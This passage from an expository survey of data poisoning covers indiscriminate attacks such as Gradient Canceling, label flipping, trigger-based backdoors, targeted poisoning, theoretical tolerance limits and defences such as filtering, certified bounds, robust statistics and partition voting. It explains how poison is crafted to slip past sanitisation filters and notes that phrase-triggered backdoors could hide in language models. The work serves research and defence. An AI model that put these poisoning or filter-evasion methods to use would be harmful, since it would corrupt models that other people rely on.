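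The back-gradient attack on the convolutional network took about 90 days of computing to cause fewer than one extra error per thousand images. The 2022 attack did more damage, but it reached the 3-point yardstick only on CIFAR-10, where it lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 4.29 points and that of ResNet-18, a deeper network, by 5.54.

Flipped labels had almost no effect on the networks. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, the accuracy of the two MNIST networks fell by only about 0.1 points. This is much less damage than one would expect from the label-flipping attacks on SVMs, though those attacks used carefully chosen labels and this one followed a fixed rule.

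The study's results are also an exception to the earlier finding by Demontis and colleagues that simple surrogates usually transfer best. Poison computed for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.27 points. Poison computed for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than poison computed for logistic regression did. In this experiment, an attacker unsure of the victim's model would have done best with the most complex surrogate.

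### Weights that a small share of poison cannot produce

A year later, the same researchers asked whether the damage was small because the attacks were weak or because no poison could do more. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) began by comparing poisoning with overwriting the model's weights directly. On the MNIST convolutional network, directly changing the weights by about 50% lowered accuracy by almost 25 points. The 2022 poison changed the weights by 74% but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points, evidently because it moved them in much less harmful directions.

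They showed that training cannot produce some weights unless the attacker supplies enough of the data. For logistic regression without regularisation, the reasoning is short. Training can settle on weights w only if the gradients from the clean and poisoned examples cancel. Let t = y(w·x), which is positive for a correctly classified example. Measured along the direction of w, the example contributes

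−t / (1 + e^t)

to the gradient. If the target model misclassifies many clean examples, the clean average is positive, and the poison has to cancel it with negative contributions. But no example, wherever the attacker puts it, can contribute less than −0.278. The number of attack points, as a share of the clean set, must therefore be at least the clean average divided by 0.278.

Suppose the target model gives every clean example a score of 2 or −2, so that t is 2 where it is right and −2 where it is wrong:

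| Clean examples the target model gets wrong | Minimum poisoning share, relative to the clean set |
|---|---|
| 10% | no minimum |
| 15% | 22% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 40% | 202% |

No attack can produce those weights with less poison than this. Least-squares regression has no such minimum, because a single example can exert an unlimited pull in any direction.

The threshold depends on the model's particular weights, though, so two models with the same error rate can have different thresholds. Dividing all the weights of the last model by ten leaves its labels unchanged, so it still gets 40% wrong. But its scores are now 0.2 and −0.2, the clean average becomes slightly negative, and the threshold disappears if attack points may lie anywhere. To prove that poisoning can't cause a given loss of accuracy, a defender would have to rule out every model with that loss, which Lu and colleagues note may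 be too much to compute.

The result also led to a better attack, called Gradient Canceling. The attacker first finds harmful weights by changing the model directly, then adjusts the attack points until their gradient cancels that of the clean data at those weights. This avoids retraining the victim's model at every step. According to figures that Suya and colleagues quote, attack points equal to 3% of the clean set raised the error of a convolutional network on MNIST by 9.6 percentage points and that of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 13.7. The best attack from the year before had raised them by 1.11 and 5.54, so the weakness of earlier attacks accounted for much of the apparent robustness of neural networks in 2022.

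Separation and spread don't fully explain these figures. Suya and colleagues applied their measures to the features inside the two networks. ResNet-18 separates the CIFAR-10 classes better than the other network separates the digits, yet its error rose more. The measures seem to work when the same kind of model learns from different data, but not across very different models.

### Pre-trained networks and the appearance of the poison

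Many users now take a network that somebody else has trained, keep its weights fixed, and train only a linear classifier on the features it produces. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, attacked the training of this classifier and assumed that the pre-trained network was trustworthy. The attacker knew the network's weights, the training data and the training procedure.

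They tested two cases. In the one they call fine-tuning, the linear classifier trains on the same images as the network did, now with labels. In transfer learning, it trains on a different data set. With attack images equal to 3% of the training set, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by:

| Condition on the attack images | Fine-tuning | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.54 points | 39.35 points |
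| Must resemble clean images | 2.50 points | 4.40 points |

The unrestricted images had pixel values far outside the normal range and were unrecognisable, so even a simple check would remove them. Requiring the images to resemble real ones reduced the damage by about nine-tenths. The second row shows that an attacker who must get past a human inspector is still a threat, but the damage is close to that in the 2022 results.

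Lu and colleagues attributed part of the loss to the difficulty of the optimisation, and split the task into three stages. The attacker chooses harmful weights for the linear classifier, computes features that would produce them, and searches for realistic-looking images with roughly those features. This did more damage than the direct attack under the same restriction. They also tried making small changes to every training image, a method other researchers had developed to make data useless for training. It was much less effective against a linear classifier on a fixed network.

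Suya and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion about pre-trained features. They trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from networks of increasing quality, and found that attacks added less error when the features were better. The two results are consistent because Suya and colleagues' attacker had to keep each feature within the range that clean images produce. Good features keep the classes apart, but that helps much less if the attacker can give the classifier features that no real image would produce. Their first test also favoured the defence, since the networks had already trained on trucks and ships. When the researchers left those classes out of the networks' training, better features still reduced the damage, but the relationship was weaker.

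### Flipped labels and hidden triggers in 2026

Recent measurements of simple attacks agree with the older ones. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training images. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, and tested on 2,000 unaltered images. Test accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

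| Data and classifier | Clean accuracy | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

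Of the 18 results, only the SVM on clothing with 5% of the labels flipped passes the yardstick, and it passes narrowly. The attacks made the random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, misclassify at most 15 more of the 2,000 test images. Khan and Abusaqer ran each test with a single random seed, so differences of that size may be due to chance. Their SVM was also weak, since other researchers' linear SVMs reach about 93% accuracy on the full MNIST data.

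In the same study, the researchers also tested a backdoor. They stamped a small white square in the corner of 5% to 20% of the training images and labelled those images as class 0. The trained models then classified 96.7% to 100% of test images from other classes as class 0 when the images carried the square. Accuracy on MNIST images without the square fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. The random forest, which had resisted the flipped labels, was as easy to backdoor as the linear models.

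A backdoor attack only has to add one rule to the model, which the clean data do not contradict because they contain no white squares, whereas an indiscriminate attack has to overturn rules that thousands of clean examples support. But a backdoor attacker must also be able to add the trigger, the white square, to the input later.

Attacks on one chosen input need no trigger, and they too can succeed with little poison. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set with changes too slight for people to see. They tried to make ResNet-18 assign each of 100 pictures of planes to each of the nine wrong classes. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between pairings of picture and wrong class. In 59% of the pairings the attack succeeded in all eight trials, while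 in 17% it succeeded in fewer than 40% of them. Xu and colleagues found that pictures which the clean model classified correctly throughout training were the hardest to poison, and argue that evaluations should concentrate on those.

The distinction between general damage and hidden behaviour matters even more for language models. Indiscriminate poisoning would make a model's answers to ordinary questions worse, which routine tests could detect. A backdoor might leave those answers alone and change the model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Khan and Abusaqer cite work by Bowen and colleagues in which relatively small shares of poisoned data could, under some settings, make larger language models highly susceptible to harmful behaviour. That finding concerns harmful behaviour, so it does not show that a small share of poisoned data can make a large language model less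 accurate in general.

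## Defences and proven limits on the damage

Barreno et al. (2006) and Mei and Zhu (2015) both proposed defences against poisoning but did not test any. Barreno et al. called their suggestions "speculative work". Their main suggestion was regularisation, which penalises complicated rules. A heavier penalty makes the model depend less on the data, including any that an attacker supplies.

A heavier penalty also reduces the influence of honest data. In the earlier example with four measurements that add up to 10, the learner's estimate is 10/(4 + λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2, and an attacker who raises one measurement by 1 raises the estimate by 0.2. With λ = 6, the same change raises the estimate by only 0.1, but the estimate from clean data falls to 1, further from the true average of 2.5.

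Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, agree that regularisation limits the effect of any single point, but report that stronger regularisation can make a classifier easier to poison. A flexible model can fit a small group of attack points and still classify the clean data correctly, but a heavily regularised one may be unable to do both, so the attack points continue to shift its decision boundary.

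Barreno and colleagues also suggested testing the detector after each round of training on a set of known intrusions, variants of them and random points that resemble them. If the detector missed unusually many, someone might have tampered with it. This test can only catch attacks that affect the intrusions in the set. Their third idea, the partly random boundary mentioned earlier, raises the ordinary error rate, and they left open how much randomness to use.

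Mei and Zhu proposed that defenders compute the best attack on their own data to learn which points an attacker would most want to change, then ask human analysts to check those first. These would be the most extreme years in the lake data, and legitimate emails with a high count of the word "credit" in the spam filter's data. The advice depends on guessing how the attacker measures effort, though, because an attacker who spreads small changes over nearly every winter leaves an analyst little to find.

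Mei and Zhu also warned that what they call robust learning is not a suitable defence against poisoning. It assumes that the learner trains on clean data and that an adversary may alter later inputs by up to some fixed amount. If the training data are poisoned, a robust learner will guard against further changes to data that are already wrong, and Mei and Zhu expected the resulting model to be too blunt to be useful. They thought a defence would have to be "doubly robust", and they left the problem open.

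### How much malicious data any learner can tolerate

Long before these proposals, Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if malicious examples make up less than ε/(1 + ε) of its training data.

A simplified version of the proof, close to the one in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), requires only simple counting. Suppose the target is 5% error and one newsletter makes up 5% of all mail. The newsletter may be spam or legitimate, and no other email indicates which. Among 1,000 clean training emails, about 50 are copies of the newsletter with the correct label. The adversary adds 50 more copies with the wrong label.

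The learner now has 50 copies labelled spam and 50 labelled legitimate, whichever label is correct. If it guesses wrong, it will misclassify every future copy, and its error will be 5%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because both counts grow together. The adversary needed 50 of 1,050 examples, or 4.8%. As a share of the clean data alone, the limit is ε.

The theorem covers any algorithm, however much time or data it uses, and makes very weak assumptions about the set of possible rules. But it assumes an adversary who knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's current state. It also concerns a guarantee that must hold for every distribution and every correct rule in the set.

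Kearns and Li also showed that if the set of possible rules is finite and the malicious share is below ε/4, any rule that disagrees with close to the fewest possible training examples will probably meet the target, given enough data. For 5% error, the tolerable share therefore lies between 1.25% and 4.8%. But finding such a rule may take too much computation. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Kearns and Li also gave a general way to make an efficient algorithm tolerate a malicious share of roughly log(s)/s, where s is the number of clean examples it needs. For s = 1,000, that is about 0.7%, and about one in a thousand samples of that size contains no malicious examples. A learner can therefore train on many samples and keep the rule that does best on further data.

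Random errors are far easier to tolerate. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had shown that, for some kinds of rule, an efficient learner can cope with any rate of random label errors below 50%.

The limit does not predict what will happen on a particular data set, because the proof uses data chosen to suit the attacker. The newsletter is a hard case because a learner can learn nothing about it from other emails, whereas a handwritten 7 resembles thousands of other 7s. With attack points equal to 3% of the clean set, no learner can guarantee an error below 3% on every distribution, but an ordinary learner's error can be much higher. In the experiments of Suya and colleagues, the error of an SVM under such an attack stayed close to 3% on the digits 6 and 9 but went far above it on the Enron emails.

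### Filtering the training data

The most common practical defence is data sanitisation, which removes suspicious points before training. A simple filter computes the average of each class and discards perhaps the 5% of points furthest from their own class's average. In the earlier nearest-mean example, the poison point at 9.5 lies 11 units from the average of its labelled class, so a filter that allowed a distance of 3 would remove it. The most damaging point the attacker could still add would be a falsely labelled one at 1.5, which raises the error from 2.6% to 2.8%.

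Distance from the average is a poor test for poisoned points when there are many features. Suppose each of 784 features varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical clean point then lies about 2.8 from the average, because small deviations in all the features add up. An attack point may lie at the same distance but have its whole deviation in the one direction that affects the classifier. It would then pass a distance test despite being 28 standard deviations from the average in that direction.

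The "slab" filter deals with this by measuring distance only along the line between the two class averages. Other filters discard points that a first model fits badly, points far from their nearest neighbours, or points that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data. The reject-on-negative-impact test for spam is similar, but it discards points based on their effect on accuracy.

### A bound on what gets through

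A filter that stops known attacks may fail against new ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore looked for an upper bound on the damage from any attack that passes a given filter. As the previous section noted, training picks the model with the lowest combined loss on the clean and poisoned data. That loss cannot exceed the combined loss of any other permitted model θ. Each attack point can add no more to θ's loss than the worst point the filter lets through. Losses are never negative, so the resulting limit on the combined loss also applies to the trained model's loss on the clean data alone.

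If the attack points equal a share s of the clean set, the trained model's average loss on the clean data is therefore at most

U(θ) = average clean loss of θ + s × largest loss of any point that passes the filter

This holds for every θ, so the defender looks for the θ that gives the lowest bound.

The one-dimensional example from the previous section shows how much the filter matters. The classes have means of −1.5 and 1.5, and the classifier f(x) = x has an average hinge loss of 0.12 on clean data. If the filter rejects anything more than 3 from the mean of its class, the worst permitted point is a negative example at 1.5, with a loss of 2.5. For s = 3%, the bound is 0.12 + 0.03 × 2.5, or about 0.20. The classifier f(x) = 1.4x lowers the bound to 0.18. Every misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1, so no attack that passes this filter can push the error above 18%. If attack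 points could lie as far out as 78, the bound from f(x) = x would be about 2.5, which is too high to limit the error rate.

To find a good θ, the method repeatedly finds the permitted point with the largest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on that point and on the clean data. The points it finds form an actual attack, which shows how much damage is possible. If the filter is fixed and the loss is convex, the gap between the damage from this attack and the upper bound shrinks as the number of points grows.

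The bound is approximate because it assumes that the loss on clean training data is a good estimate of the loss on new data, and that the filter does not discard clean points the model needs.

### Images and text

Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the filter knows the true class averages, which gives the defender an advantage. They combined the distance and slab filters and trained an SVM on about 13,000 images of the digits 1 and 7. Even with attack points equal to 30% of the clean set, the certified bound on the hinge loss stayed below 0.1. No attack they tried raised the test error above 4%. Results on the Dogfish images were similar.

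The attack by Steinhardt and colleagues reached the upper bound on these images, so the bound was tight. Simple label flips did much less damage, and a gradient attack of the kind that Biggio and colleagues used seemed to get stuck at local maxima. Mei and Zhu had claimed convexity, which would have ruled this out, but they told Steinhardt and colleagues that the claim was incorrect.

Text was much easier to attack. The IMDB data contain 25,000 reviews, and the features record which of about 90,000 words appear in each. With attack points equal to 3% of the clean set, the test error rose from 12% to 23%, even though the filter again used the true averages. Steinhardt and colleagues attributed the difference to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the region where attack points can pass the filter without moving the classes further apart. Suya and colleagues later measured a similar relationship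 on other data. The certified bounds for text were well above the damage the attacks caused, so they locate the true worst case less precisely.

In practice the defender has to estimate the class averages from data that may already contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that did so, an attack with 30% poison raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%, and on Dogfish from 1% to 22%. The attack points moved the averages, which rotated the slab so that the same points passed the filter, much as the attacker in the 2006 analysis shifted the sphere. On the digits, the filter still protected the classifier if the attack points were no more than 5% of the clean set.

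### Attacks that anticipate the filter

Koh and colleagues then asked whether common filters withstand an attacker who knows about them. They tested five filters, all of which estimated what was normal from the poisoned data. The existing attacks that they tried failed against these filters. New attacks, designed with the filters in mind, got past them. With attack points equal to 3% of the clean set, the test error of a linear SVM rose as follows:

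| Data set | Error before the attack | Error with filters in place |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 12% | 29% |

Without any filter, the best attack that Suya and colleagues ran on Enron added 32 percentage points, so the filters may have prevented some, but far from all, of the damage.

The filters failed because they look for individually unusual points, as random errors tend to be. An attacker can choose all the poison points together so that none stands out. Koh and colleagues conclude that a defence must account for attacks aimed specifically at it, and that testing it only against basic attacks may give a false sense of security. However, their attacker had major advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the defence and the test set. They also considered only automatic filters, so a person might still notice that some attack points look odd.

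More recent filters for neural networks also have weaknesses. *SAGE* (2026) cites a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which none of five criteria for selecting clean images was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Such filters also tend to discard a lot of clean data. Other filters need a set of examples verified as clean. One of them uses 20% of the training data for this set by default, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy at detecting poison falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%. *SAGE* proposes a small verified set of both known poison and clean examples, since investigations of an attack usually find both.

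### Robust statistics

Another approach leaves suspicious points in the data but uses estimates that a few bad points can't move far. The simplest is the median. In the nearest-mean example, a single point at 9.5 moved the average of ten negative points by one unit. It would move their median by about 0.1 on average, and a point at 9,500 would move it no further. If a classifier placed its boundary halfway between the medians, its error would rise by only about 0.02 percentage points. But on clean, bell-shaped data, it takes about 57% more examples for the median to be as precise as the mean.

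Taking the median of each feature separately works less well when there are many features. If an attacker shifts each of 784 medians by 0.05 standard deviations, the combined shift is 28 times as large, or 1.4 standard deviations. In 2016 two groups, one led by Ilias Diakonikolas and the other by Kevin Lai, published efficient methods that largely avoid this growth in error.

One such method works because poison cannot move an average far without also increasing the variance. If 3% of the points are poison, all placed at the same spot, they must lie about 33 standard deviations away to move the average by one standard deviation, which makes the variance in that direction about 33 times as large. The defender finds the direction with the most excess variance, removes or downweights the most extreme points along it, and repeats. If the attacker must keep the variance within 10% of its normal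 value, the same 3% can move the average by only about 0.06 standard deviations.

This is still a form of filtering, but it comes with a guarantee for the estimate, even if some poison remains. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the clean data, such as how much they vary in each direction. Steinhardt and colleagues noted that such guarantees apply only to specific algorithms, some of them quite complicated, and that they describe the general behaviour of the error without giving useful figures for a particular data set. Their own bound gives such a figure, but it applies only to a particular filter and relies on approximations.

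### Voting over separate parts of the data

Most of these guarantees concern average accuracy or the accuracy of an estimate, so an operator can't use them to determine whether an attacker could have changed the label of one particular email. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave a guarantee for each input without assuming anything about the distribution of the data.

The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote of their predictions. Every training point belongs to exactly one part, so adding or removing a point affects one model and can change at most one vote. Five poisoned points can therefore change at most five votes, however the attacker chooses them.

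Suppose 15 models vote on an email, and 10 of them label it spam. In the worst case, each bad point turns a vote for "spam" into a vote for "legitimate":

| Bad points added | Votes for "spam" | Votes for "legitimate" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | spam |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | spam |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | spam |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | legitimate |

Two bad points cannot change the label. In general, the guarantee covers a number of bad points equal to half the winner's lead in votes, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. An operator whose data may already contain two bad points can also count the votes and know that the label would have been the same without them.

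Each point must be assigned to a part based only on the point itself. If the defender split a list into consecutive blocks, a point inserted at the top would push others across every boundary and affect many models. Levine and Feizi assigned each image by the sum of its pixel values. They also sorted the images and fixed the random numbers used in training, so that the same part always produced the same model. Altering an existing point counts as two changes, because the altered version may fall in a different part.

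Each model has much less data to learn from, and this is what the defence costs. Levine and Feizi also built a version for attackers who can change only labels. Its models share features learned from all the training images without their labels, so each needs labels only for its own part. The last column gives the number of changes up to which at least half of all test images were both correctly labelled and guaranteed to stay so:

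| Data and permitted changes | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, added or removed images | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, added or removed images | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, added or removed images | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, added or removed images | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
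| CIFAR-10, labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

The vote works well on MNIST. With 3,000 parts, each model learns from about 20 images and is wrong half the time, but the errors mostly cancel. The convolutional network in the previous section reached 99.1% on clean data, so the defence lowers accuracy by three to six percentage points, while tolerating changes to as much as 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks exceed 90%, the general version loses at least 20 points and tolerates only nine changes in 50,000 images. Using more parts gave worse results on CIFAR-10 because the individual models became too weak.

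Protecting against label changes alone is much easier, provided the images can be trusted. On the digits 1 and 7, a specialised version had 95.5% accuracy, and all its correct answers would stay the same even if 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels were flipped. An earlier method by Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues, which averages over random label flips, certified robustness to 175 flips on CIFAR-10.

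These figures overstate the damage from indiscriminate attacks because they are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of bad points for every test image. A real indiscriminate attack has to use one set against all of them.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if an accurate prediction needs n clean examples, the largest number of bad points that a training set of N examples can tolerate is proportional to N/n. Voting defences split the data into parts and train a model on each, so parts of about n examples give roughly N/n votes. If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its models learn from as few examples as possible.

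### Fewer parts and tighter guarantees

The calculation above assumes that a single bad point is always enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* replaces this assumption with a count of the label flips each model can withstand. Suppose three models agree on a label, and changing their votes takes 40, 60 and 100 flips respectively. The earlier calculation guarantees the result against only one flip. But an attacker has to change two votes, which takes at least 40 + 60 = 100 flips, so the result is safe against 99.

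With this information, the data often need not be split into many parts. On CIFAR-10, 10 heavily regularised models withstood 219 flips for the median correctly classified image, while 1,000 such models withstood 173. On MNIST, the number fell from 356 flips with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had better guarantees than a vote. These results show how to divide the data for a given kind of model, but they do not set a record, because Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models had already tolerated 392 flips on CIFAR-10 by a stricter measure.

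These guarantees cover only changes to labels. They are exact for infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like SVMs or similar models with a particular kernel, but only approximate for networks of finite width. The SVM version also needs a very small C. The paper describes the resulting accuracy on clean data as competitive but acknowledges that such a small value may not be best for accuracy.

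Splitting the data lowers accuracy most when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify items using the links between them, such as citations between papers. On one citation data set, dividing the labels among 100 models cut clean accuracy to just over 20%. Also training the models on unlabelled items generally restored it to between 70% and 80% across the data sets tested. If the attacker can tamper with both labels and links, the defender can split the data into only about 10 parts, and the vote then provides almost no guarantee against even one change.

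In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) asked how few training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gives a chosen input the wrong label. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Their program therefore computes a lower and an upper bound on the number of flips for each input.

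On 15 data sets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training labels. In one case, flipping two of 1,404 labels was enough for a linear classifier to label a handwritten 0 as a 4. Training does not necessarily find such a classifier. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels their program picked on that data set and trained a classifier, it gave only 17% of the test images the intended wrong label. But the lower bounds guarantee little protection, because they averaged less than one flip on 11 of the 15 data sets.
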